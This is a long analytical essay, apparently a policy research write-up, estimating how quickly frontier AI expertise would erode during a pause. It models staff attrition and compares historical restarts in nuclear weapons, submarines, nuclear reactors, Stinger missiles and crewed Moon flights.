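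It would be a mistake to apply that rate to frontier engineers, because in the study a roboticist who joined a company and stopped publishing would look like someone who had given up robotics. The study tracked more than 100,000 scientists in astronomy, robotics and ecology, and dated their entry from their first article in their field's main journals, according to Taylor's *Scientists Don’t Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*. Roboticists left fastest of the three groups, probably because so many found jobs in industry, according to Lab Manager's *'Dropout' Rate for Academic Scientists Has Risen Sharply in Past 50 Years*.

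A later study has the same limitation. Kwiek and Szymula's *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. Kwiek and Szymula point out that someone who stops publishing may still be teaching, managing research or using their training at a company.

The rates also vary widely between countries. Among women in medical research, 72% in Portugal were still publishing after ten years, compared with 42% in Germany. This suggests jobs and institutions strongly affect who stays.

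Scientists who get through the first few years leave more slowly. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) found that among those who first published in 2000 and were still active five years later, 4.7% of men and 5.2% of women stopped publishing in the following year. Even these rates overstate the loss of skilled people, because the most common career for Americans with science doctorates is outside universities (Edwards, Acheson-Field and colleagues, *Mapping scientists' career trajectories in the survey of doctorate recipients*, 2023).

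AI companies lose staff quickly, but mostly to each other. Over two years, Anthropic kept 80% of its staff, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, according to Fortune (2025). That is equivalent to losing 11%, 12% and 18% a year. Of the researchers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to the data company Zeki, cited in Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*.

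If all of DeepMind's leavers followed the same pattern, only 40% of the 12% who leave each year, or just under 5% of staff, would go anywhere else. Many of those people must have joined start-ups or universities and kept working on AI. AMiner found something similar in a very small sample. By February 2023, four of the ChatGPT contributors had left OpenAI for DeepMind, GitHub, the AI company Gretel.ai and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

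### Who would come back?

These figures cover a period when a researcher who leaves one frontier developer can join another. A pause would remove that option, and most frontier staff would have to find different work almost immediately. To estimate how many would be available for a restart, it helps to separate those who would return for a high salary from those who would not return at all.

An engineer who spent ten years writing trading software would probably be in the first group. The job would have kept some of their skills in use, and an AI company could offer several times their pay. They should also be able to retrain, because AI companies already hire people with much less relevant experience. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had never worked in machine learning before they joined, according to the company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

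Money would not bring everyone back, though. Some early employees now hold shares that could make them billionaires (Fortune, 2026), so another large salary might mean little to them. Others might have become ill or come to believe that training frontier models was wrong.

Top researchers also say they care about having enough computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to choose their technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Those preferences could help a restart, because someone who left when they lost access to a large cluster might return as soon as one was available.

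A single country could have trouble restarting if its researchers moved abroad during the pause. The Hoover Institution found that 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. If a pause removed the main reason to live in San Francisco, more foreign researchers might go home. They would still be in the worldwide pool, but an American company might have to persuade them to return and get them visas.

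There is no direct measure of how many people permanently leave frontier AI each year, so the next table uses two assumed rates, 2% and 5%. Both are based on DeepMind's loss of nearly 5% a year. The 2% rate applies if a good offer would bring back about three in five of those who leave, and the 5% rate applies if almost none would return. The table starts with the middle estimate of 7,500 frontier technical staff, all of whom are assumed to retire at 65.

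| Length of pause | Nobody changes career for good | 2% a year leave for good | 5% a year leave for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7,050 | 5,750 | 4,200 |
| 20 years | 5,950 | 3,950 | 2,150 |
| 30 years | 3,300 | 1,800 | 700 |
| 40 years | 450 | 200 | 50 |

At the 2% rate, career change would remove more people than death and retirement in the first 20 years, but fewer by year 30. If people retired at 70 instead of 65, about 700 would remain after 40 years instead of 200. These totals include all willing people below retirement age, regardless of how much skill they would have lost by then.

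A steady annual rate may be wrong, since many people would decide early in the pause whether they wanted to return. If a fifth of the group ruled out returning in the first year and nobody else ever did, about 5,600 people would be left after ten years, close to the figure at the 2% rate. After 20 years, about 4,750 would be left, 800 more than at the 2% rate.

The most talented people might not be the last to leave. Milojević and colleagues found that scientists' early productivity and citations did not reliably predict how long they would stay. The same could be true of engineers during a pause, and the best of them would also have the most attractive offers from other industries.

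### What if newcomers kept joining?

Assuming that nobody joins the group of experts simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic. Unless a pause also banned teaching and small experiments, students would still learn machine learning, and companies would still train new staff to adapt and run existing models. Some of those people could join a frontier project if one became legal.

Suppose a newcomers become capable of frontier work each year at an average age of 27, leave for good at 2% a year and retire at 65. After 40 years, the number of people in the pool would be:

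N = 200 + 25.5 × a

The 200 are the remaining members of the original group. The 25.5 is the sum of the shares of each year's newcomers who remain after deaths and career changes. Newcomers from the first two years would already have retired.

With 50 newcomers a year, the pool would have about 1,500 people after 40 years, more than seven times as many as with no newcomers. With 100 a year, it would have about 2,750, and just under 290 a year would keep it at 7,500. By comparison, frontier developers may have added about 2,100 technical staff in the past year.

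Newcomers would have a much smaller effect over 20 years, because so many of the original group would still be available. Fifty newcomers a year would raise the total from 3,950 to about 4,750. After 40 years, the size of the pool would depend much more on how many people had joined than on how many original members remained.

What newcomers could learn to do would depend on the rules of the pause. If companies could still train models on a few hundred chips, new engineers could learn through practice to curate data, run small-scale experiments and do post-training. If the law banned all training, most newcomers would have only courses, old papers and finished models to learn from. In either case, they would have no experience of keeping a training run going across tens of thousands of chips, and after 40 years the few people with that experience would be in their sixties.

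## What happened when nuclear weapons work stopped?

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Its weapons laboratories stayed open, but their designers lost the full-scale trials that had taught earlier designers the job. *Without Testing* (Martz, 2014) calls testing the most important tool in 50 years of weapons development. A pause that banned only the largest training runs would put AI engineers in a similar position.

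In 1995 two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argued that a long enough halt could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons. MacKenzie included the article in a later book, *Knowing Machines* (1996). The argument has four steps:

1. Designing a weapon that works takes judgement as well as physics and computer programs.
2. People acquire that judgement by working on real weapons beside experienced designers, and nobody has managed to write it all down.
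3. If design and testing stop for long enough, perhaps two generations, and no successors learn the trade, the judgement dies with the people who have it.
4. Anyone who later wanted weapons could still read the documents, but would have to work out the rest again, and that might be no easier than it was the first time.

In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists accepted that textbook physics would survive anything short of social catastrophe. They also could not rule out a crude weapon made by people willing to take short cuts. But they claimed that renewed work would be slow and would look more like reinvention than copying, which might give other countries time to detect it.

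### Judgement that nobody could write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. By then designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines. One interviewee thought the programs explained 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers were pleased if a test came within 25% of the predicted result. They needed experience to know which parts of a prediction to trust. One tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

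New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They brought their simulation results to senior colleagues, who had seen enough tests to judge whether the results made sense. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy in the late 1980s. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives only fifty for the height of the Cold War. As with lead experts in AI, the number depends on whom you include, but all these figures are tiny for a programme that employed many thousands of people.

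The factories relied on judgement too. Their documents were never exact enough for a stranger to make an identical part, so workers learned to work out what was missing. When a part had a scratch or a nick, a designer had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such queries a month for each type of weapon.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress how hard they would be to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the role of judgement was not denied by the minority who supported a ban, or by the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. That makes the testimony more credible, but it comes mostly from people who worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler designs may need less judgement.

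### Was it easier the second time?

The physicists who started the American programme badly underestimated how many people it would need. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

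Some of them went back to universities as soon as the war ended. The laboratory carried on without them, but other countries had to start with whatever documents and people they could get. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | detailed description from a spy |
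| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | none known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | very little |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | uncertain |

Britain had the best start of the later programmes. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the original work. But none of them had seen every part of the project, and knowing what the finished product looked like was not enough to make it. An early plan for British atomic research, covering both reactors and weapons, allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 there were over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

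The Soviet team had no such veterans. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing several times that number. American officials believed that Pakistan later received a complete Chinese design and still took several years to master it.

Even inside the United States, access to the records did not bring quick success. Livermore opened in 1952 with the right to use Los Alamos's data, but few of its staff had designed a weapon and relations between the laboratories were poor. Its first three tests were disappointing, and its first success came in March 1955. Dennis points out that the laboratory had chosen to try unfamiliar designs, so we can't attribute all of the trouble to inexperience.

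The table is weaker evidence than it looks. All of these countries had to produce their own nuclear material, which took far more people and money than design, so the dates don't show how long design alone would have taken. Budgets and urgency also varied between countries. The later countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outsiders lacked something essential.

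They also knew that a bomb could be built, whereas before 1945 only the Americans and the British had been confident enough to commit large resources to one. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but will probably make it slower and costlier, with more early failures. That seems a fair reading of the record, and it is a more modest claim than that nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

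### After the last American test

The American government tried to prevent the loss MacKenzie and Spinardi had described. It gave the laboratories several billion dollars a year for better simulations and experiments short of a nuclear explosion. Designers used the results to certify each year that the existing weapons would still work.

Most designers with real testing experience must have retired by now. A recruit who needed ten years of training would have had to start by 1982 to finish before the last test. Someone who did so at 28 would be at least 72 today. Even someone who joined at 28 in 1991, and saw only a year or so of testing, would be 63.

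Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, described three generations of weapons designers in a 2005 essay. The first invented the weapons, and the second learned by helping to design and test new ones. The third has had to learn mainly from simulations and old test data. Gusterson thought the science had become more elaborate while its practitioners had less room to do anything new.

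In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos describes a similar fear among its staff. One senior engineer worried that younger colleagues who had never worked at the test site might be unable to carry out a test. He also found it hard to promise recruits challenging work, and asked the anthropologist how to "save a dying culture".

Yet the anthropologist judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" overall, nearly fifteen years after testing stopped. Many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* attributes this partly to the staff's shared identity and their belief that the work mattered, which MacKenzie and Spinardi had largely left out. The paper came from Sandia, another weapons laboratory, so it is an insider's view.

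In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied more directly to the uninvention argument. He argued that people rebuild tacit knowledge as they use it, so it does not simply run down over time. A laboratory that keeps working on weapons by other methods will keep producing experienced people, though they will have different experience.

It is hard to know whether the new judgement is as good as the old, and an earlier halt gives some reason for doubt. When the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, staff came to trust their computer programs more, especially once some of the older designers had left. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that staff had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Today's simulations are far better, and designers say they now understand that problem. But without full-scale tests, a laboratory could go on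 making a similar mistake for decades.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank with hawkish views on nuclear policy, argues that critical design skills have already atrophied and that the laboratories rely too much on simulation. It wants new warhead projects so that a new generation can practise. Its argument supports a policy it already favours, so it is weak evidence of how much skill has been lost.

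*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) gives clearer evidence of decline in the ability to carry out a test. A 1993 presidential directive required the government to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of deciding to do so. The test site ran exercises and kept a list of retired staff it could call on. But in 2021, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the government would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse.

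In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that a simple nuclear test would take six to ten months if the government waived some of the usual procedures, and that a test to develop a new capability would take five years. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, may therefore have been too pessimistic when he said that the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

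The skills that designers kept using after 1992 seem to have lasted much better than the ability to run a test. But the United States has never met the conditions of the uninvention argument, because it kept training designers. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal but has never tried to rebuild one. So nobody has yet tested what would happen after two generations without new designers.

### Fogbank

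The best-known case of lost knowledge in the weapons complex involves Fogbank, the code name for a classified material that a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making in 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish a type of warhead that contained Fogbank, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and plants, had to make more.

In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NNSA had kept few records of the process. Almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The resulting problems added $69 million to the cost of the programme and delayed it by at least a year.

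Engineers had production working again by 2008, but following the old process had not been enough, according to an account Los Alamos published in 2009. The old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and a modern cleaning step removed that impurity. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better interviews with retiring staff would not have solved the problem.

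This year the United States regained the ability to produce another specialised weapons material, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). In both cases, production resumed after a gap of about 20 years, but the organisation still existed, had plenty of money and was making one part of a product it otherwise understood.

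### Plutonium pits

Restarting pit production has gone much worse. Pits are the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and the United States made them in large numbers at Rocky Flats in Colorado until production there stopped in 1989. Los Alamos made about 30 between 2007 and 2011, and then production stopped again.

The current plan, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), is to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The law required at least 10 in the 2024 fiscal year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman said the answer was classified.

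In April 2026, 37 years after Rocky Flats stopped making pits, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" making them, as Salem (2026) reported in *EnergySec*. Wright's goals were 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030. The 2030 goal looks doubtful because GAO reported in February that the Savannah River plant was due for completion in September 2035, at a cost of over $22 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Unless the plant opens much earlier, Los Alamos would have to make far more than its planned 30 a year to meet that goal.

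By October the NNSA had set a budget of $23.5 billion for the plant's main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

Much of the delay has causes other than forgotten skills. The Savannah River plant isn't finished, and Los Alamos has had trouble buying the sealed cabinets in which staff handle radioactive material. Planning has also been poor. In 2020 GAO recommended a single master schedule for plutonium work, and Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that the NNSA still hadn't produced one by December 2025. By April 2026 it also had no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost that met GAO's standards. The NNSA has had trouble with construction in general, including projects that have nothing to do with pits.

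For much of the period, the country also had little urgent need for new pits because it had thousands of old ones, and some experts think this is still true. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the NNSA is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say doesn't exist. Doubts about the need for new pits would have slowed the restart too, so although the programme is good evidence that a restart can take decades, it is weak evidence that lost expertise is the reason.

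### Making a halt hard to reverse

Ritchie uses the same history to ask how a country that gave up nuclear weapons could make the decision hard to undo. In weak decline, a country stops making a technology but keeps the people, plants and institutions behind it, so it can restart fairly easily. In strong decline, the plants have gone and the skilled people have scattered or died, so restarting is still possible but very difficult. Ritchie accepts that a determined country could probably rebuild its weapons given enough time and money, so no disarmament is completely irreversible.

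The American nuclear weapons programme began to lose expertise in the 1990s, although nobody had ordered it to wind down. Senior officials lost interest after the Cold War, nuclear careers became less attractive, experts left, and plants closed because of safety and environmental problems. Congress then set up commissions on the loss of expertise, and the government spent heavily to stop the decline.

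That reaction suggests that a pause might not erode the ability to build frontier AI as much as some people hope. President Clinton tried to win support for a treaty banning nuclear tests by promising to keep modern laboratories, attract skilled staff and stay ready to resume testing. The Senate rejected the treaty anyway. Governments might well agree to pause AI only on similar terms, with public money to keep a team ready. If so, the pool of experts would shrink more slowly than retirement and career changes alone would suggest.

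A government can also try to control where unemployed experts go. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and its partners paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to keep them from selling their skills to other countries. A similar program could keep AI engineers from joining a secret project during a pause, but it would also let some of them maintain their skills.

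### How much of this applies to AI?

The main weakness in the analogy is that software can be copied exactly, whereas two batches of a material made to the same instructions can differ. A laboratory that kept its code, data and finished models would start again with far more of its old work intact than the engineers who had to recreate Fogbank.

Software can still have a version of the Fogbank problem, as the GPT-4.5 bug showed. Old training code could depend on a quirk of a chip or library that nobody had noticed, and fail when engineers move it to new machines.

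Tests are also much cheaper in AI. A nuclear test destroyed the device being tested and many of the instruments, and it cost so much that designers had to compete for a place on the schedule. An AI engineer can run many small experiments in a week, keep a full record of each, and change a setting and try again when one fails, so lost skills should come back faster.

This advantage shrinks if the largest runs are illegal. Engineers could then study small cases and simulate large ones but never check the result at full size, like weapons designers after 1992. They might become overconfident, as the designers did after 1958, because fewer and fewer of them would remember a failed prediction. But they would discover the mistake in the first large run after the pause, and would probably lose some months and a lot of computing time.

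The nuclear record best supports the analogy with AI on the role of experts. Both fields have relied on a few experts who learned their judgement largely from colleagues, and other staff depend on that judgement. But AI experts seem to take less time to train. The ChatGPT team was so young that few of its members can have served anything like a weapons designer's ten-year apprenticeship. Machines may also take over more of the work. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy.

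On the evidence of this one industry, the loss of judgement during a long pause would by itself probably delay an AI restart by months or a few years. The delay could be much longer if the chip factories and data centres had also closed, since the pit programme suggests that rebuilding plants can take longer than retraining people.

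## How did other industries restart after decades?

Nuclear weapons designers kept working after testing stopped, but some other industries let major work lapse, lost many of the people who knew how to do it, and then tried to start again. Examples include British nuclear submarines, Western nuclear reactors, the American Stinger missile and crewed flight to the Moon. All of these restarts ran late, by about three years to more than twelve. Official inquiries tended to blame the delays partly on lost skills, and also on bad estimates, unfinished designs and poor management.

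### British submarines

For three decades Britain built nuclear submarines almost without a break, nearly all of them at one shipyard in Barrow-in-Furness. The first boats of successive classes entered service eight to ten years apart, so designers could move from one class to the next. The gap between the Vanguard and Astute classes was 16 years, according to *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Ministry of Defence. RAND estimated that about 200 designers and engineers, working continuously, could have preserved the skills between classes. People took 10 to 15 years to develop the skills to lead a design.

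The yard never closed. It started its last Vanguard-class submarine in February 1993, delivered it in 1999, and started HMS Astute in January 2001. But its workforce had fallen from over 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard took on surface ships, which kept some people employed but used few of the skills specific to submarines. Many suppliers had also left the industry.

*Learning from Experience* (2011), a second RAND study, describes what happened next. In 1997 the ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. The company's designers worked near London, far from the builders in Barrow. The ministry expected new design software to save labour, but the software raised costs because few British designers had used anything like it. To stay on schedule, the yard began building before the drawings were ready. It also installed pipes and cables early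 because the contract paid for them by volume, and later had to rip some out.

By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late. The ministry had been slow to notice, having cut its own team at the yard from about 50 people to four.

Much of the recovery relied on help from abroad. In 2003 the ministry brought in Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, a dozen in Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They got the design software working, helped produce the construction drawings, and taught the yard to fit out sections of the hull before joining them. An Electric Boat employee eventually ran the whole project for the British contractor.

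Even with that help, the first boat was 57 months late and the contract went 53% over its original price. Some of the lost experience mattered only at the end of the build. The yard hadn't tested the first boat of a new class for almost 17 years, and after the launch an oil pump failed and damaged two turbine generators. Scott reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* that lost knowledge and skills had affected everything from design to commissioning over the 25 years before 2026.

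RAND traces most of the trouble to two events, the end of the Cold War and the government's decision to cut spending and hand its responsibilities to industry. It criticizes both the ministry and the contractor for not allowing for the gap when they estimated the cost and schedule, but it doesn't say that Britain should have avoided the gap at any price.

### One reactor design in three countries

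In December 2007 the French electricity company EDF poured the first concrete for Flamanville 3, a reactor on the Normandy coast. Work on France's previous reactor had begun 16 years earlier. EDF expected to finish in 54 months for €3.3 billion. The reactor joined the grid in late 2024, about 12 years behind schedule, at a cost of roughly €13.2 billion, according to Relance 2030's *Flamanville EPR*. The French Court of Auditors had estimated the full cost, including financing, at €19.1 billion, as Enerdata's *Flamanville-3 nuclear project's cost may rise by €6.7bn (France)* reports.

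In 2019 EDF's chief executive asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong at Flamanville. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), drew on about 70 interviews and described a loss of skill at almost every level. EDF was out of practice at running a huge project. Its design offices issued specifications that nobody could meet, and component factories had gone years with little nuclear work. Inspectors were so busy with paperwork that they lost sight of the manual work.

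Welding was the worst problem, because France didn't have enough qualified welders. Brackets for the reactor building's crane passed inspection but then turned out to be full of flaws, which caused a delay of more than a year. In 2010 the manufacturer found defects in 80% of the welds attaching fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel, and the repairs lasted until 2015.

Folz also found many causes that had little to do with lost expertise. EDF had barely started the detailed design when it launched the project, and it later made about 4,500 changes. Rules on nuclear pressure equipment had changed in 2005, and manufacturers and regulators spent years working out what the new rules required. EDF didn't appoint a full-time project director until 2015.

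EDF tried to break down the overrun, as it stood before mid-2018, by cause. The last column below combines its figures for contracts and engineering, weighting each by the size of its overrun. The combined figures are approximate because EDF's figures use prices from different years.

| Cause | Contracts (€5.55 billion over) | Engineering (€1.65 billion over) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| More work and materials than planned | 35% | 27% | 33% |
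| New rules | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Effects of delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems | 38% | 9% | 31% |

The table has no row for lost skill. Bad welds would mostly count as mishaps, with some of their cost counted under delay. If lost skill caused everything in those two rows, it would explain about half of the overrun. The true share is probably lower, because any new design has mishaps. But inexperience may also have contributed to the first row, since EDF badly misjudged how much work the reactor would take.

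China built two reactors of the same design as Flamanville at Taishan, starting in 2009 and 2010, while work went on at several other Chinese sites. The Taishan reactors took 110 and 113 months, whereas Flamanville took about 204 months to reach the grid. By 2019 China had been building reactors steadily for about 20 years. Finland's reactor of this design, built by a French and German consortium, took about as long as Flamanville despite having a different owner and regulator, which suggests a problem with Europe's suppliers.

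But Taishan had other advantages. Its builders learned from the mistakes in Finland and France, had more room on the site, and kept the same managers throughout. So the nearly eight-year difference between Taishan and Flamanville probably overstates the effect of lost skill. Even with a well-practised workforce, the Chinese reactors were almost five years late and cost about 60% more than planned.

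EDF's plan was also a poor benchmark. Two earlier French reactors had taken 142 and 98 months from first concrete to loading fuel. Flamanville took nearly four times as long as EDF had planned, but only about one and a half to two times as long as those reactors.

The Court of Auditors blamed much the same things as Folz: unrealistic estimates, poor organisation, weak supervision and a failure to notice that the industry had lost technical skill (World Nuclear News' *French auditor calls for financing guarantee for future EPR projects*). The finance minister gave EDF a month to produce a plan to address problems such as skills shortages (World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*).

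### Vogtle

The American gap was longer. In 2012 regulators gave permission to build two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978. An engineer who was 30 in 1978 would have been 64 by then. The owners expected the reactors to open in 2016 and 2017 and cost about $14 billion in total. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion.

As in France, the builders were learning a new design that nobody had finished. Factories delivered large prefabricated sections late and with faults. Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was by then also running construction, went bankrupt in 2017. The owners took over management and hired Bechtel to complete the work.

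No one has separated the effect of lost skill from the other causes of delay at Vogtle, the way EDF tried to at Flamanville. The effect must have been substantial after 34 years, but the unfinished design and the bankruptcy would have caused serious delays anyway.

### The Stinger missile

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile made by Raytheon. The company's president, Wes Kremer, exaggerated when he said in 2023 that it had been out of production for 20 years (Defense One, *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production*, 2023). The American military hadn't bought one for 18 years, but *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) found that the programme had started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders. The factory that makes the rocket motors had also produced about 9,000 flight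 motors since 2007, partly for foreign orders and partly to extend the life of old missiles (L3Harris, 2024).

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Stinger missiles from its own stocks and needed to replace them. The Pentagon placed an order within 20 days of receiving the money, so funding was not the obstacle. But most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired, and some of the electronic parts were no longer sold.

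Raytheon brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach the new ones. It took long-unused test equipment out of storage. It still had the blueprints from the 1970s and kept the old methods, including fitting the nose cone by hand. Automating the work would have required redesigning the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, and getting the weapon certified again.

Officials first thought production for the new order could resume in 2023, but by late 2025 they expected the first deliveries in mid-2026 at the earliest. Kremer attributed the long wait mainly to setting up the factory and training staff. But Selinger reported in *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says* that the line was already making about 40 missiles a month, using up its stock of an old sensor. The army expected missiles with a redesigned sensor from 2026, the same year as the delayed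 deliveries. If trained workers could already build 40 a month, a shortage of parts probably delayed the deliveries more than factory setup and training did.

The skill of building Stinger missiles has since spread. Raytheon is doubling production, with a German company making the guidance section and final assembly taking place in the Netherlands, according to Forecast International's *Sustaining the Stinger* (2026).

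Loidolt also compared the Stinger with three other missiles sent to Ukraine. Production rose most for the missiles that the army had been buying steadily before the war, and extra money after the invasion made much less difference than those earlier orders. Output of a more complex Patriot interceptor doubled, while output of the Javelin anti-tank missile, whose production line had been barely active, rose by only 14% in two years.

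### Back to the Moon

The last Apollo crew flew to the Moon in December 1972. The next people to make the trip were the four astronauts of Artemis II, who left on 1 April 2026, according to the space blog modemworld.me. They flew round the Moon and came home safely. An Apollo engineer who was 25 when this 53-year gap began was 78 when it ended.

Artemis has not yet landed anyone on the Moon. Artemis III was to have been the first landing, but NASA has changed it to a docking test in Earth orbit in 2027 and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028, according to Starlust's *NASA resets Artemis roadmap, shifts Artemis III from crewed lunar landing*. In October 2026, NASA was still aiming to land by 2028.

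NASA kept launching people into Earth orbit for most of those years, and it built the new rocket partly from space shuttle engines and boosters. Skills specific to Moon flights were harder to keep. A capsule coming back from the Moon hits the atmosphere much faster than one returning from Earth orbit, so it needs a tougher heat shield. NASA revived the Apollo heat shield material but changed how workers applied it. ABC News (2025) reported that pieces of the charred shield broke away on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material. It changed the return path for Artemis II, and its later analysis confirmed that the shield had worked.

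Not every fault was a sign of forgetting. Engineers found a hydrogen leak while fuelling the Artemis II rocket in February 2026 and replaced some seals (OPB's *NASA eyes March 6 to launch 4 astronauts to the moon* (2026)). Hydrogen had also leaked from the shuttle when its engineers were in constant practice.

In 2010 Congress told NASA to have its new rocket, the Space Launch System, ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. NASA's inspector general found in 2023 that contracts for the boosters and engines alone were about $6 billion over the original projections. The inspector general blamed the assumption that reusing shuttle parts would save time and money, because fitting old and new parts together was much harder than expected.

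Lack of funding probably explains more of the 53-year gap than lost skill does. NASA received over 4% of federal spending at the height of Apollo, and now gets less than 0.5%. For most of the gap, the president and Congress were not both willing to pay for a return to the Moon.

### The cases side by side

| Restart | Gap | What had gone | How it came back | Delay | Cost against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
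| Astute submarines | 16 years between first boats | designers, suppliers, government overseers | American designers and closer oversight | 57 months | 53% over |
| Flamanville 3 | 16 years between construction starts | welders, project managers, factory skills, experienced inspectors | repairs, outside specialists, a stronger project team | about 12 years | about 4 times |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | 34 years between approvals | builders, suppliers, regulators' experience | new managers and a new builder | about 7 years | more than double |
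| Stinger | 18 years without an American order | assembly workers, electronic parts | retired staff as teachers, redesigned parts | about 3 years | no reliable figure |
| Crewed Moon flight | 53 years between flights | Apollo staff, rocket and heat-shield production | shuttle parts, test flights | 6 years for the rocket | $6 billion over on engines and boosters |

Lost drawings hardly feature in these accounts. People, parts and suppliers were much harder to replace.

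The length of the gap is also a poor guide to the delay. The submarine and the French reactor both followed gaps of 16 years, but the reactor's delay was more than twice as long. Other problems probably explain much of the difference. The next table gives a rough judgement of how much each cause contributed.

| Cause | Astute | Flamanville | Vogtle | Stinger | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | large | large | probably large | some | some |
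| New design | some | large | large | little | large |
| Stricter rules | little | some | some | little | some |
| Weak management | large | large | large | little | some |
| Vanished suppliers | some | some | some | large | little |

The rows overlap. People learn to manage huge engineering projects by doing it, so some of the bad management in Britain and France resulted from the gap. An inexperienced team is also more likely to start building too early. But a government that signs a contract at an unrealistic price would get into trouble even with an experienced workforce.

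### What makes a restart easier?

Continuing with related work helps preserve expertise, but it has to be very close to the work that stopped. Building surface ships did not keep the Barrow yard ready to design submarines, and maintaining France's existing reactors did not preserve enough welding or factory skills to build a new one. Small foreign orders kept some of the Stinger missile's supply chain going. In AI, training models on a few hundred chips is close to frontier work in most respects, so a pause that allowed it would help preserve expertise. Running existing models is more like maintaining old reactors, so a pause that allowed only that would preserve less.

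Veterans can restore skills quickly if they are still around to teach. The Raytheon retirees who taught Stinger production were in their seventies. Frontier AI technical staff have an estimated average age of 36, so after a 30-year pause they would average 66, still younger than those instructors. They would be out of practice, as the Raytheon retirees were.

The United States was able to rescue Britain's Astute programme because it had kept building submarines. After a worldwide pause in AI, no country could offer such help unless someone had violated the pause. If only one country had paused, its companies could hire experienced people from abroad, as Britain did.

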